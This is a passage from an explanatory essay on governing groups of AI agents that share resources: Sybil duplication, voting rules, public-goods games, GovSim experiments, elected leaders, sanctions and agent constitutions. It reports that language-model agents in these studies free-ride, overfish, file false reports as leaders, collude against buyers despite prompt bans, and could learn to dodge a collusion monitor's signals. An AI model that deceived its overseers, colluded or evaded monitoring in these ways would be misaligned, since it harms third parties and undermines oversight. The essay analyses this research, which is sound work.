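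The same arithmetic applies to any scarce right to act, such as slots on a shared booking system. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026), a single-author preprint, sets it out as a series of theorems. If an allocator gives *N* agents equal shares regardless of who owns them, an owner of *m* agents gets m/N, and can bring that share as close to 100 per cent as it likes by adding agents. To guarantee each of *M* owners a share near 1/M, an allocator has to track ownership and add up what each owner's agents receive.

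The proofs are only a few lines long, and the results are elementary. Computer scientists have studied the underlying problem, called a *Sybil attack*, since at least 2002. One of Fernandez's proofs also needs a correction. To show that individually correct decisions can add up to an unfair result, he lets one agent use all the capacity before a second arrives. But by his definition of capacity, the second agent would still have its full quota. The example works if the two agents share one limit.

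Fernandez proposes a quota that limits each of M owners to 1/M of the capacity, however many agents it registers. In a simulation with eight duplicates among 12 agents, the duplicates' owner took 66.7 per cent of the slots under the rules that ignore ownership and 33.3 per cent under quotas. Both figures follow from arithmetic alone. Quotas can also leave capacity idle. If two of three owners have no work, two-thirds of the capacity goes unused unless the rule lets the third owner borrow it. Fernandez also assumes a fixed and correct list of who owns which agent, which an open market lacks.

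Duplicate identities affect payments as well as votes. In the auction for a single transfer, a supplier gains nothing by bidding under several names, since an extra bid can only lower the price it receives. In the auction for chains, it can gain. If the alternative costs €10, a supplier that can do the hotel and transport work together for €2 receives €10 when it bids under one name. If it poses as two suppliers with costs of €1 each, it receives €18.

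AgentSociety gives each agent a vote regardless of who owns it. Suppose one owner enters eight copies of an agent with a competence of 0.4, and the two rival agents have competences of 0.9 and 0.8. A single copy would not be critical and would earn nothing. With eight, the owner can collect their votes in one copy and pass them all to the best rival. That copy is now critical, because it would have won by eight votes to two if it had kept them. If the best rival had to signal just over 0.8 to attract the votes, the payment formula gives the owner of the copies about 0.8 and the agent that does the work about 0.1 plus its base cost.

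### Voting rules that ignore the number of votes

A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody gains by voting under extra names. The median rule for heating a shared apartment fails this test, even though it gave none of the three colleagues a reason to misreport a temperature. If Chloe, who wants 24 degrees, opens two more accounts, the requests become 18, 21, 24, 24 and 24, and the median rises from 21 to 24.

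*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, wherever the theorem applies, a voting rule that treats all voters alike lets some voter gain by misreporting their preferences or by voting under several names.

More is possible when voters choose a set, such as the list of suppliers that a firm may use, and each voter's opinion of one supplier does not depend on which others are on the list. The 2025 paper reports a result by Fioravanti and Massó that under every rule that is strategy-proof and false-name-proof and can produce any list, a supplier needs either a single vote or everyone's vote to get on the list. With a threshold in between, such as three votes out of five, an owner with one vote can open two more accounts to supply the other votes. Duplicates don't help when one vote is enough, because the owner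 already has it, or when everyone must agree, because extra votes in favour cannot cancel a rival's vote against.

Neither rule is much use in an open market. The first lets any supplier put itself on the list, and the second lets any newcomer register an account and keep all its rivals off. If a rule makes duplicates useless, its result can't depend on how many voters support an option, and measuring that support is usually the reason for holding a vote.

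Charging for each account doesn't stop a supplier from buying extra votes if each vote is worth more to it than the fee. If an extra vote is worth €50 and an account costs €10, the supplier will buy more accounts. The firm therefore has to verify owners before it counts votes. It can ask each supplier for a legal identity and a list of its agents, and check whether several suppliers belong to the same parent company. Then it can give each owner one vote, or another weight that the owners have agreed on. Until then, auctioning each job separately is a safer way to choose a supplier than any vote among the agents.

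## A shared resource that agents can exhaust: elected leaders and penalties

In an auction, the firm that needs a job done pays for it and sets the rules. Competing firms can also depend on a resource that none of them pays for alone. Suppose five travel firms share a database of checked fares. Each euro that one firm's agent spends on checking saves the five firms two euros in total, split equally, so the firm that spends the euro gets back only 40 cents. Even if its agent had perfect information and checked only the routes it knows best, the firm would do better to leave the checking to the other four.

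This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each participant gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Routing and pooled information don't solve it, because no agent is making a mistake.

### How large a penalty has to be

Economists study such cases with the *public-goods game*. Each of *N* agents starts with *e* units and contributes some of them to a common project. The game multiplies the total by α and divides it equally. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write the payoff of agent *i*, which contributes c_i, as

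(e − c_i) + α(c_1 + … + c_N)/N.

Contributing one more unit costs the agent 1 and returns α/N. For the five firms, α is 2 and *N* is 5, so the return is 0.4 and the loss 0.6, whatever the others do. If each firm starts with ten units and contributes either all or nothing, the payoffs are:

| Firms that contribute | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 20 | – |
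| Four | 16 | 26 |
| One | 4 | 14 |
| None | – | 10 |

All five firms prefer 20 to 10, but each can raise its own payoff from 20 to 26 by dropping out.

A penalty of 0.6 for each unit withheld cancels the gain, and anything above 0.6 makes contributing the better choice. In general, the penalty must be at least 1 − α/N. If the firms notice a missing contribution only one time in five, the penalty has to be five times as large, or 3 per unit. If the multiplier is at least the number of agents, a firm gets back at least one unit for each unit it contributes, so the firms need no penalty.

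Ownership has a similar effect. A firm that runs *m* of the five agents gets back 0.4*m* for each unit it contributes. With three agents it gets back 1.2, so it gains by contributing even if the other two agents give nothing.

### GovSim and the fishing lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on this problem in a simulation called GovSim. In its best-known scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then publishes the catches, the agents talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, fishing ends for good.

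The agents face the same temptation as the firms. While the fish stock has room to grow, a ton that one agent leaves in the water becomes two tons next month. If the five agents share those two tons equally, the agent that left the ton gets back 0.4 tons for the one it gave up.

Agents have more reason to hold back over many rounds than in one. Five agents who each take ten tons a month keep the lake full and catch 120 tons each in a year, whereas agents who empty it in the first month get 20 tons each. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to hold back, as long as the others would respond to it taking more by taking more themselves.

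Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs across the fishing scenario and two similar ones. That figure fell to 33.3 per cent when a newcomer instructed to pursue only its own profit joined four agents that had been fishing for three months.

Piatti and colleagues traced many of these failures to agents that didn't work out the later effects of a large catch, a problem that has little to do with temptation. A prompt about those effects helped considerably. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), it tells each agent that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication and compared two ways of reasoning from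 the same inputs. Each agent either predicted what the others would do or used its public role and the shared scene to work out how the group should divide the task. The group's total gain was 207 with the first method and 400 with the second, although the payoffs were the same.

If agents exhaust a shared resource, the designer should therefore first tell them the sustainable amount and how to share it, and add penalties only if the overuse continues.

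### Newer models

More recent models do better in some commons. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents draw on a pool of $120 that doubles each round. Groups running on GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3-70B preserved the pool for 12 rounds in all five of their runs. Groups on o4-mini did so in two. But agents in this game give up little by holding back, because they also earn a share of whatever they leave in the pool. Taking $3 earns an agent one point but immediately reduces its earnings from that share by 0.75 points.

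Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used a harsher version of the lake. Each of five agents needs seven tons a round, and one that can't cover this from its catch or its savings drops out permanently. Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, five times each. The agents could talk but not make binding rules. A full lake could supply 50 tons a round, and the agents needed 35 in total, yet all five survived 12 rounds in only 52.5 per cent of runs. Abundance and conversation were clearly not enough to keep these models' agents from starving, though five of the eight models are the smaller versions in their families, and larger ones may do better.

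### Electing a leader

Agents that can't agree on restraint by talking might follow a leader. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. In this version, the lake also holds 100 tons of fish, but the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between one and three. Groups of eight or 20 agents fish for up to six cycles.

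In the elected groups, four agents are candidates, each with a set personality. An *altruistic* candidate puts the group's catch above its own, and a *prosocial* one wants both to do well. An *individualistic* candidate cares only about its own catch, and a *competitive* one wants to catch more than the others. At the start of each cycle, every candidate writes a plan for managing the lake. The other agents each vote for one candidate, and the one with the most votes wins.

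The winner has few powers. All the agents see its plan before they decide how much to catch, and it opens the discussion afterwards. At first, only the winner sees the true catches, and it writes a report on them, which may be false. It can't limit anyone's catch or fine anyone for overfishing.

Faulkner and colleagues compared these groups with leaderless groups and with groups that had one permanent leader of a given type. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with prompts that either asked for honesty or allowed deception. The table averages their published results over all eight combinations of model, group size and prompt. A total catch of 100 tons means the agents emptied the lake in the first cycle.

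| Leadership | Total catch, tons | Cycles survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 |
| Elected | 172 | 4.7 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 188 | 5.5 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 170 | 5.3 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 141 | 2.6 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised welfare, measured by the total catch, by 55.4 per cent and survival time by 128.6 per cent compared with no leader. The averages in the table imply smaller gains of about 43 and 58 per cent. The effect varied between models. With honest prompts and eight agents, none of the leaderless GPT-4o groups lasted six cycles, while 63 per cent of those with elected leaders did. Leaderless Gemini groups already lasted 5.9 cycles on average but fished too little, catching 114 tons compared with 213 under elected leaders.

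### Whether the election matters

Faulkner and colleagues also found that groups with elected leaders had 16.7 per cent more welfare than groups with permanent ones. But that comparison averages all four types of permanent leader, including the competitive one, which nearly always emptied the lake in the first cycle. A permanent prosocial leader beat the elected average on total catch in seven of the eight combinations. It also shared the catch more equally. With GPT-4o and honest prompts, groups under this leader scored 0.97 on an equality index that runs up to 1, compared with 0.79 for elected groups.

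An election is therefore useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which candidate is prosocial. An owner who can write the leader's instructions can make the leader prosocial and skip the election. The voters favoured altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

Even the difference between good and bad leaders may have little to do with leadership. The permanent competitive leader tried to catch between 23 and 65 tons per cycle for itself, depending on the model and prompt, and that catch could ruin the lake almost by itself. The elected groups also differed from the leaderless groups in having four agents with set personalities. To isolate the effect of the election, a study would have to use the same four candidates in every run and choose the leader by lot in half of them.

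Giving a leader more power can make a shared resource more likely to run out. In one of Borah's variants, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the other three agents took, but has the same limit as they do. In another, a "king" also chooses last but may take everything that remains. Averaged over the six models in the main comparison, the pool lasted 12 rounds in 90 per cent of runs when all the agents were equals, 47 per cent with a boss and 23 per cent with a king. GPT-5 groups preserved the pool in every run with a boss and in none with a king. Each single-model figure comes from only five runs, but the drop is large. An agent that sets limits for the others should either have a limit too or have no share in the resource.

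### Agents that can punish

A leader who can only persuade cannot change the agents' payoffs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents change each other's payoffs directly. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6. Members of one group could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target.

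When all seven agents are in the same group, each token contributed returns 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so an agent that keeps all 20 gains 15.4 compared with contributing them. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing that agent, it loses 18, which leaves it worse off than if it had contributed. But each of the six would rather leave the punishing to the other five, so agents can free-ride on punishment as well as on contributions.

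The table shows how some of the models behaved. Free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
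| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The last four are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Three of them free-rode often, although the results for o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning come from a single run each. Explanations from o1-mini included the standard argument that contributing nothing maximises an agent's own payoff. The fourth, o3-mini at medium reasoning, never free-rode and stuck to moderate contributions.

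The experiment doesn't show that punishment caused the cooperation. The agents chose their own group, and models inclined to contribute may also be inclined to join a group with sanctions. GPT-4o hardly punished anyone, and all the models gave more rewards than punishments. In the human experiment this one was based on, people punished more often than they rewarded.

### Binding agreements with newer models

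These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the contrast between reasoning and other models has since faded. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and two other models. In four social dilemmas played once, all the recent models nearly always chose the selfish action, whether they reasoned or not. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four. The instructions may partly explain the selfish choices, because Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no goal. An instruction to maximise the firm's own gain is more realistic than no goal for agents that work for competing firms.

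Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. In some games the agents met the same partner repeatedly, or met new partners whose past behaviour they could see. In others they could hand their decision to a *mediator*, a program that acts for everyone who delegates to it and whose plan is public. In others they could sign a *contract* that made payments between them depend on what each one did. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and chose one by approval vote. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone is selfish and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

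| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners, with longer records of past behaviour | 0.23 |
| New partners, with simple records | 0.32 |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

A contract can work exactly like the penalty in the derivation. In the study's three-player public-goods game, each unit contributed returns half a unit to the contributor, so a penalty of half a unit for each unit withheld removes the gain from withholding. In theory, all five arrangements can sustain full cooperation among self-interested agents, so the differences in their results reflect how well the models used them.

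Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what happens when users gradually switch to whichever model earns most. Average payoffs rose to 0.99 or more with repeated partners, mediators or contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no arrangement, as the more cooperative models lost their users.

The vote only selected the contracts' terms, and the simulation then made every payment automatically. Real firms may not have that advantage. Five travel firms could vote for the same terms, but they would also need someone able to collect the money.

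### Laws that agents write for themselves

Rehm let the agents on the lake write their own binding rules. After each harvest, an agent could propose a law as a short computer program that limited catches, imposed penalties, moved savings between agents or expelled a member. A checker tested the law and showed voters its effects. If a majority approved, the software applied it in every later round, so no agent had to give anything up to enforce it.

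With a full lake, the number of runs in which nobody starved rose from 21 in 40 (52.5 per cent) to 30 in 40 (75 per cent). The increase isn't statistically significant after a correction for the six comparisons that Rehm made.

Laws hardly helped when the lake's capacity shrank to 56 tons. Only one run in 40 with laws ended without starvation, compared with none without them. The lake could supply only 28 tons a round, enough for four agents but not five. A penalty can stop an agent from taking more than its share, but an equal share was 5.6 tons and each agent needed seven. The group had to live on savings or decide who would leave.

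The agents often proposed expelling someone but almost always voted against it. Their decisions also depended on how the software presented the law. In a separate test, the same law won approval 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would come only in a later crisis. If changing the preview can affect votes this much, a majority vote among agents is a poor guide to what they accept.

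Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5 to 15 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance. With a common reserve of 100 tons, 27.5 per cent of runs (11) avoided starvation, and all five agents survived in ten of them. When a resource is too small for everyone, adding to it can help more than changing who makes the rules.

### Ostrom's principles

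The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people managed to share fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, in some cases for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she set out eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to follow. Four of them are directly relevant to these experiments.

With clear boundaries, users know who may draw on the resource and how much there is. GovSim's greedy newcomer shows that one additional user can disrupt a group that had reached an understanding. Among software agents, users must also know who owns each agent, because an owner could otherwise get a larger quota by registering more agents.

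*Monitoring* means that a user, or someone who answers to the users, checks the resource and how much each user takes. GovSim publishes every catch. In the groups with elected leaders, only the leader saw the figures at first, so a leader could hide its own overfishing for a while.

*Graduated sanctions* impose a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for repeated or serious offences. Suppose the five travel firms charge 0.2 for the first unit withheld and 1.2 for each one after that. A firm whose agent withholds one unit by mistake pays only 0.2. A firm that withholds two gains 1.2 and pays 1.4. A firm can still profit by cheating once, and it can repeat this if it can rejoin under a new name, so graduated sanctions need a boundary that stops firms from rejoining this way.

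*A say in the rules.* Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Ostrom reasoned that users know local conditions and can adapt the rules to them. Copies of one model with the same information have less to add, but agents from different firms may each know something about their owner's needs that the others don't.

The other principles are that rules should suit local conditions, disputes should be easy and inexpensive to settle, outside authorities should respect the users' right to organise, and large systems should have several layers of organisation.

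In 2012, Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis turned these principles into rules that a computer can apply. They used the event calculus, a form of logic that records which events make a statement true and which make it false. For example, admission to the group gives an agent the right to request a share, and taking more than its allocation makes it liable to a sanction. A program can use the record of events to determine who is a member, what each member may take and what penalty it faces. In their simulations, the principles helped groups of agents keep both the resource and their members for longer. The agents were simple programs, so the results don't show whether language models would follow such rules or look for gaps in them. Later research on self-governing groups, including *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (2024),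 draws on this work.

### Could one owner set quotas or train the agents to cooperate?

A single owner has much simpler options than any of these. If one firm runs all five agents, each unit contributed returns two units to that firm, so it has no dilemma to solve. It can also write a limit into the software. On GovSim's lake, a program that refuses any catch above ten tons would keep the lake full every month, however much the agents tried to take.

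The owner of a shared resource can sometimes limit its use without controlling the agents or asking them to vote. A company that runs a booking system, for example, can cap the requests from every customer's agent. To set the cap, it needs to know how much use the system can sustain. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) tests whether sustained use is feasible with a social-planner calculation, which finds what a single decision-maker controlling all use would do. The limit may have to change with conditions. In the elected-leader experiment, where fish multiplied by a random factor, a quota that suited average growth would have shrunk the stock after a bad cycle. On Rehm's shrunken lake, a central planner would have faced the same choice as the voters about who should go short.

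Training or prompting agents to cooperate works well when one owner controls them all. Tewolde and colleagues point out that with several owners, it depends on every user or model provider doing the same. If four of the five travel firms use cooperative agents, the fifth can earn 26 while the others earn 16. The four then have a reason to replace their agents, as users did in the simulation where cooperative models died out.

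Neither solution is available when the agents have separate owners who can change their instructions and nobody already controls access to the resource. The owners then have to create that control by agreement, because each would otherwise have an incentive to take too much. They also have to settle who has the authority to impose it. They may vote to choose the limit or the person in charge, but the vote won't restrain anyone without monitoring and a large enough penalty.

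The five travel firms could ask an outside accountant to record what each spends on checking fares and to charge any firm that spends less than an agreed amount 60 cents for each euro of the shortfall. The money could go to the other four. If the accountant divided it among all five, the charge would have to be 75 cents, because the firm that paid it would get a fifth of it back.

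## Written rules for a group of agents: the constitution experiments

The five travel firms could put their agreement with the accountant in writing, and each could leave a deposit of €10,000 to cover its charges. The agreement also needs a rule for changing it. If three votes are enough, three firms can expel the other two and split their deposits, gaining €6,667 each. If a change takes four votes, four firms can still expel the fifth, but gain only €2,500 each. If it takes all five, no firm can lose its deposit this way.

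### When a rule should be harder to change than others

Putting some rules above ordinary decisions can protect a minority and help agents predict each other over time. A firm won't sign a year's contract for fare data if its partners may drop the charge next month. According to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), requiring more than a simple majority is meant to protect existing arrangements from accidental majorities and to prevent cycling. An accidental majority could arise if two firms' agents are offline during a vote. Cycling could occur if the three colleagues in Lisbon kept switching plans for their free evening, each time by two votes to one. If a switch required all three votes, they would keep the plan they chose first.

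Some limits should also hold however the group votes. All five firms might agree to sell their passengers' travel records, so even requiring a unanimous vote wouldn't protect the passengers. A rule against selling the records is secure only if changing the rule also requires the consent of someone outside the group.

This also makes bad rules hard to change. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) models a polarised parliament that needs two-thirds support to pass anything. In the model, almost nothing passes once enough members are independents.

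### Voting rules that can vote on themselves

A majority rule that anyone can change by majority vote may not last. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies groups that use their current voting rule to decide whether to replace it. Each voter prefers the rule that puts it on the winning side more often. Suppose each of the five firms is equally likely to favour or oppose any future proposal, independently of the others. When all five vote, each firm is on the winning side 68.75 per cent of the time. If only three had votes, those three would each be on the winning side 75 per cent of the time, and the other two 50 per cent. The three therefore gain by taking away the others' votes, and they have the majority to do it.

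Two of the three voters could propose that either of them can pass a proposal alone. Both would still get their way 75 per cent of the time, so they lose nothing by voting for this. Under the new rule, either one could then pass a proposal making itself dictator. Gafni proves that under these assumptions every rule except dictatorship can be replaced, as long as extra support never hurts a proposal and indifferent voters may vote for change. The voters in this model look only one step ahead, and more cautious ones might refuse the first change.

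Gafni contrasts this with an earlier result by the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, who considered only rules that count every voter equally. They found that simple majority is the only such rule that is stable when a group uses the same rule for ordinary decisions and for changing the rule itself. So if the firms want majority voting to last, they should first make sure a majority can't take away any firm's equal vote.

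A separate procedure for changing the rules can still fail. Gafni warns that ordinary votes usually control budgets, appointments and emergencies, and that this power can leave the higher rule in place but unenforced. Three firms that can't expel the other two could cut the accountant's pay until the accountant stops collecting charges. The accountant's appointment and pay therefore need the same protection as the charge.

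### Character, prompts and enforced rules

In AI research, "constitution" often means written principles that shape one model's character, rather than rules for a group of agents. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model critiques and revises its own answers against such principles during training. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) use the word in the same sense in *Living constitutions* when they discuss who should write the principles for a national model. These principles don't settle how the model's agents should share a database with agents from other companies.

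*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) defines a constitution for a group of agents by four features. The constitution binds every agent, no matter who built the agent. It governs how the group makes and changes lower rules, and it is harder to amend than those rules. Something separate from the agents enforces it while they work.

Several experiments on agent constitutions lack the last two features. The researchers put rules into each agent's prompt and rely on the model to obey them. The results help designers judge how effective written instructions are, but they provide less evidence about entrenched rules than the word "constitution" suggests.

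### Rules that agents wrote and rules found by search

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compared rules that agents adopted by vote with rules from an automated search. Six copies of gpt-oss-120b, in two teams of three, played three games. In a grid-world, they gathered materials for building projects and could attack or rob each other. In a public-goods game, each agent got ten tokens a round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.5. In a market, agents bartered goods in pairs, each knowing only its own stock and needs. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminated the weakest performer.

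Some groups had no rules. In others, each agent could propose two amendments every ten turns, and a simple majority could adopt them. The agents voted without discussion because Niranjani and colleagues had switched off the debate stage, though they call the process deliberation. A simple majority could also repeal any rule, so the rules had no more protection than ordinary decisions.

The remaining groups followed rules from an evolutionary search, a method that Niranjani and colleagues took from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026). A language model writes variants of a list of rules, a program plays the game with each variant, and the variants that score well become the basis for new ones. After 30 iterations, the best list stays fixed. The score, which comes from the same earlier work, is

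0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C,

where *P* is productivity, *V* the share of agents that survive and *C* the amount of conflict, each between 0 and 1. Because of the eliminations, no group could score much above 0.6. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Game | No rules | Agents' own rules | Rules from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
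| Market | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

The search did clearly better in the first two games. Under its grid-world rules, agents had to deliver materials at once and could attack only if attacked, and conflict fell to zero. But the search had an advantage because its instructions included the scoring formula, while the standard text that asked agents for amendments did not. The search worked much like a single owner testing and improving its agents' instructions.

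Niranjani and colleagues emphasize punishment. The search's public-goods rules required agents to contribute all ten tokens and to spend a token punishing anyone who contributed less. None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules adopted a rule like this, which Niranjani and colleagues attribute to a reluctance to punish fellow members. Yet 29 of those groups adopted penalties, such as a smaller share of resources for agents that contributed too little. The agents seem to have been willing to punish, but they wrongly assumed that the simulation had an authority to enforce the penalties.

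The results also don't show that punishment made the rules found by the search work. According to the published figures, no agent punished another in any public-goods run. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make agents contribute, or they may have just obeyed the instruction to contribute ten tokens. A run without the punishment rule would have distinguished between these explanations.

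### When the incentives changed

Niranjani and colleagues ran another 90 public-goods games, some of them with lower multipliers. They kept the search's rules unchanged, so agents under those rules still had to contribute everything. At a multiplier of 0.75, if six agents each contribute ten tokens, each gets back 7.5, so the group does best if everyone keeps everything. The last two columns show what the scoring formula implies for two simple cases, assuming no punishment.

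| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Rules from search | All keep everything | All contribute everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 0.350 | 0.475 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 | 0.600 | 0.475 |

The search's rules ranked best at a multiplier of 1.5 and worst at 0.75. Their score hardly changed, but only because the formula measures wealth against what full contribution would earn at the same multiplier. A group that contributes everything earns half as much at 0.75 as at 1.5 (7.5 tokens per agent per round instead of 15). Agents that wrote their own rules could see the multiplier and did better than the search's rules at 0.75. Groups with no rules did too, so most of the improvement came from not having a harmful rule.

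Groups without rules also evidently lost tokens. At a multiplier of 1.0, contributions leave the group's total wealth unchanged, so every group should score 0.475, but those without rules averaged 0.422. At 1.5, they scored less than they would have by contributing nothing. Punishment would explain the loss, since it takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, but the published figures show no punishment. Part of the advantage of the rules found by the search may therefore come from avoiding this loss, whatever caused it, rather than from more cooperation.

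Despite this problem, a fixed amount is still a poor thing to entrench. The travel firms could entrench a formula instead. If each euro of checking saves the five firms R euros in total, the charge for each euro withheld could be 1 − R/5 when R is above 1, and zero otherwise. With R = 2, this gives the 60 cents they already charge. If fares start changing so fast that R falls to 0.75, the charge disappears, and no firm has to pay for checks that cost more than they save. The firms would still need someone to measure R honestly.

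### Trade between willing parties

In the market game, neither kind of rule made a clear difference. Ten runs per condition are too few to rule out a small effect, but the rules found by the search probably added no more than about 0.05 to the score, compared with gains of 0.14 and 0.20 over no rules in the other two games. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a general rule helps little because a good trade depends on what the two agents have and want. The search produced vague advice, such as to accept fair trades.

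The game's structure suggests another reason. A trade went through only if both sides accepted it and could deliver, so each trader could already refuse any deal that would harm it, and no majority could impose one. When the travel firm buys rooms from a hotel, the two need a contract and someone to enforce it, but a constitution would add little.

This holds only when the two sides bear the consequences themselves. Two hotels can make a deal that suits both but raises prices for every guest.

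### Legislators with invented biographies

Constitutional rules ought to matter more in a legislature, where members can't each refuse a decision they dislike. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a small country with ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a news outlet and a mediator, all played by language models. They gave the agents fictional biographies that included traumas, hidden agendas and words that made them lose their composure. Over ten sessions, the agents had to cope with a 40 per cent budget shortfall and a water shortage.

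In some runs, the agents had minimal rules and debated freely. In others, their prompts contained a charter that required them to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. In a third set, they had the charter and an AI mediator that drafted compromises. Srinivasan and Patapati measured misconduct with a *power-preservation index*. To calculate it, a program scans speeches, bills and news reports for language in eight categories, such as suppressing the opposition or bypassing the legislature, and weights each instance by severity.

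The index fell from 1.85 with minimal rules to 0.92 with the charter and 0.45 with the charter and mediator. The number of laws passed rose from two to six to nine across the same three conditions. Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that institutional design can align a society of agents.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The index counts words, and a charter that tells agents to respect minorities will make them write fewer sentences about silencing minorities. An agent that took power while using the language of public welfare would score well. The biographies also prompted much of the misconduct. One of the trigger phrases was "emergency powers", and the crises were designed to provoke the agents. The runs with minimal rules mostly show that models can play the ruthless politicians their prompts describe.

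Two voting systems, two charters and two kinds of debate make eight combinations, but Srinivasan and Patapati report only three. None of the three combines the mediator with minimal rules, so the mediator might have done as well without the charter. They acknowledge that each combination had few runs and that an index based on wording has limits.

Simulations like this can still help a designer find loopholes in a draft charter before real agents do. For that purpose, the simulation should let agents break the rules, such as by passing a bill without a vote, and count those violations in the score.

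### A ban in a prompt and a ban with fines

A common objection to prompt constitutions is that nothing makes an agent obey them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a simulated market with two firms and two products. Each firm decides how much of each product to make, and prices fall as the firms' total output rises. The firms compete if both sell both products, but they can earn more at the buyers' expense by dividing the market so that each specialises in one. The language models GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, alone or in mixed pairs.

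The firms colluded severely in 50 per cent of 90 runs when they had no rules against collusion, and in 44.4 per cent when their prompts included a written ban. That difference could easily be chance. GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the ban than without it. In the third arrangement, a program outside the agents monitored output and market shares. It issued a warning at the first sign of collusion, then took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, and could then suspend the firm. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs.

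As with the charge on firms that withhold contributions, colluding is no longer profitable once the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is at least as large as the extra profit. A ban in a prompt carries no penalty, so it works only on a model inclined to obey.

The fines didn't stop the agents from breaking the rules. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were testing their own framework, and their program checked for the same signs of specialisation and concentration that they used to score collusion. A firm could learn to avoid those signs and keep prices high in some other way. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, but part of that was the fines themselves, so buyers may have gained less than the firms lost.

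Prompts can still work, though. In the public-goods game, agents followed the instruction to contribute ten tokens even though they would have earned more by keeping them. That instruction specifies one action, while a ban on collusion leaves the agent to judge which quantities count as collusion, and its own profit depends on the answer. A single owner can therefore control much of its agents' behavior with precise instructions. When agents have different owners, each owner can delete the rule from its own agent's prompt, so an agreement between owners needs enforcement outside the agents, even if the models reliably follow instructions.

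### Hard limits before scoring

Enforcement can also stop an action before it happens. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) placed a filter between a language model that designs persuasion campaigns and the 80 agents it tries to persuade to cooperate. Each agent cooperates with a probability that rises with its natural willingness and its exposure to the campaigns. Some agents are more susceptible than others, and none of them are language models.

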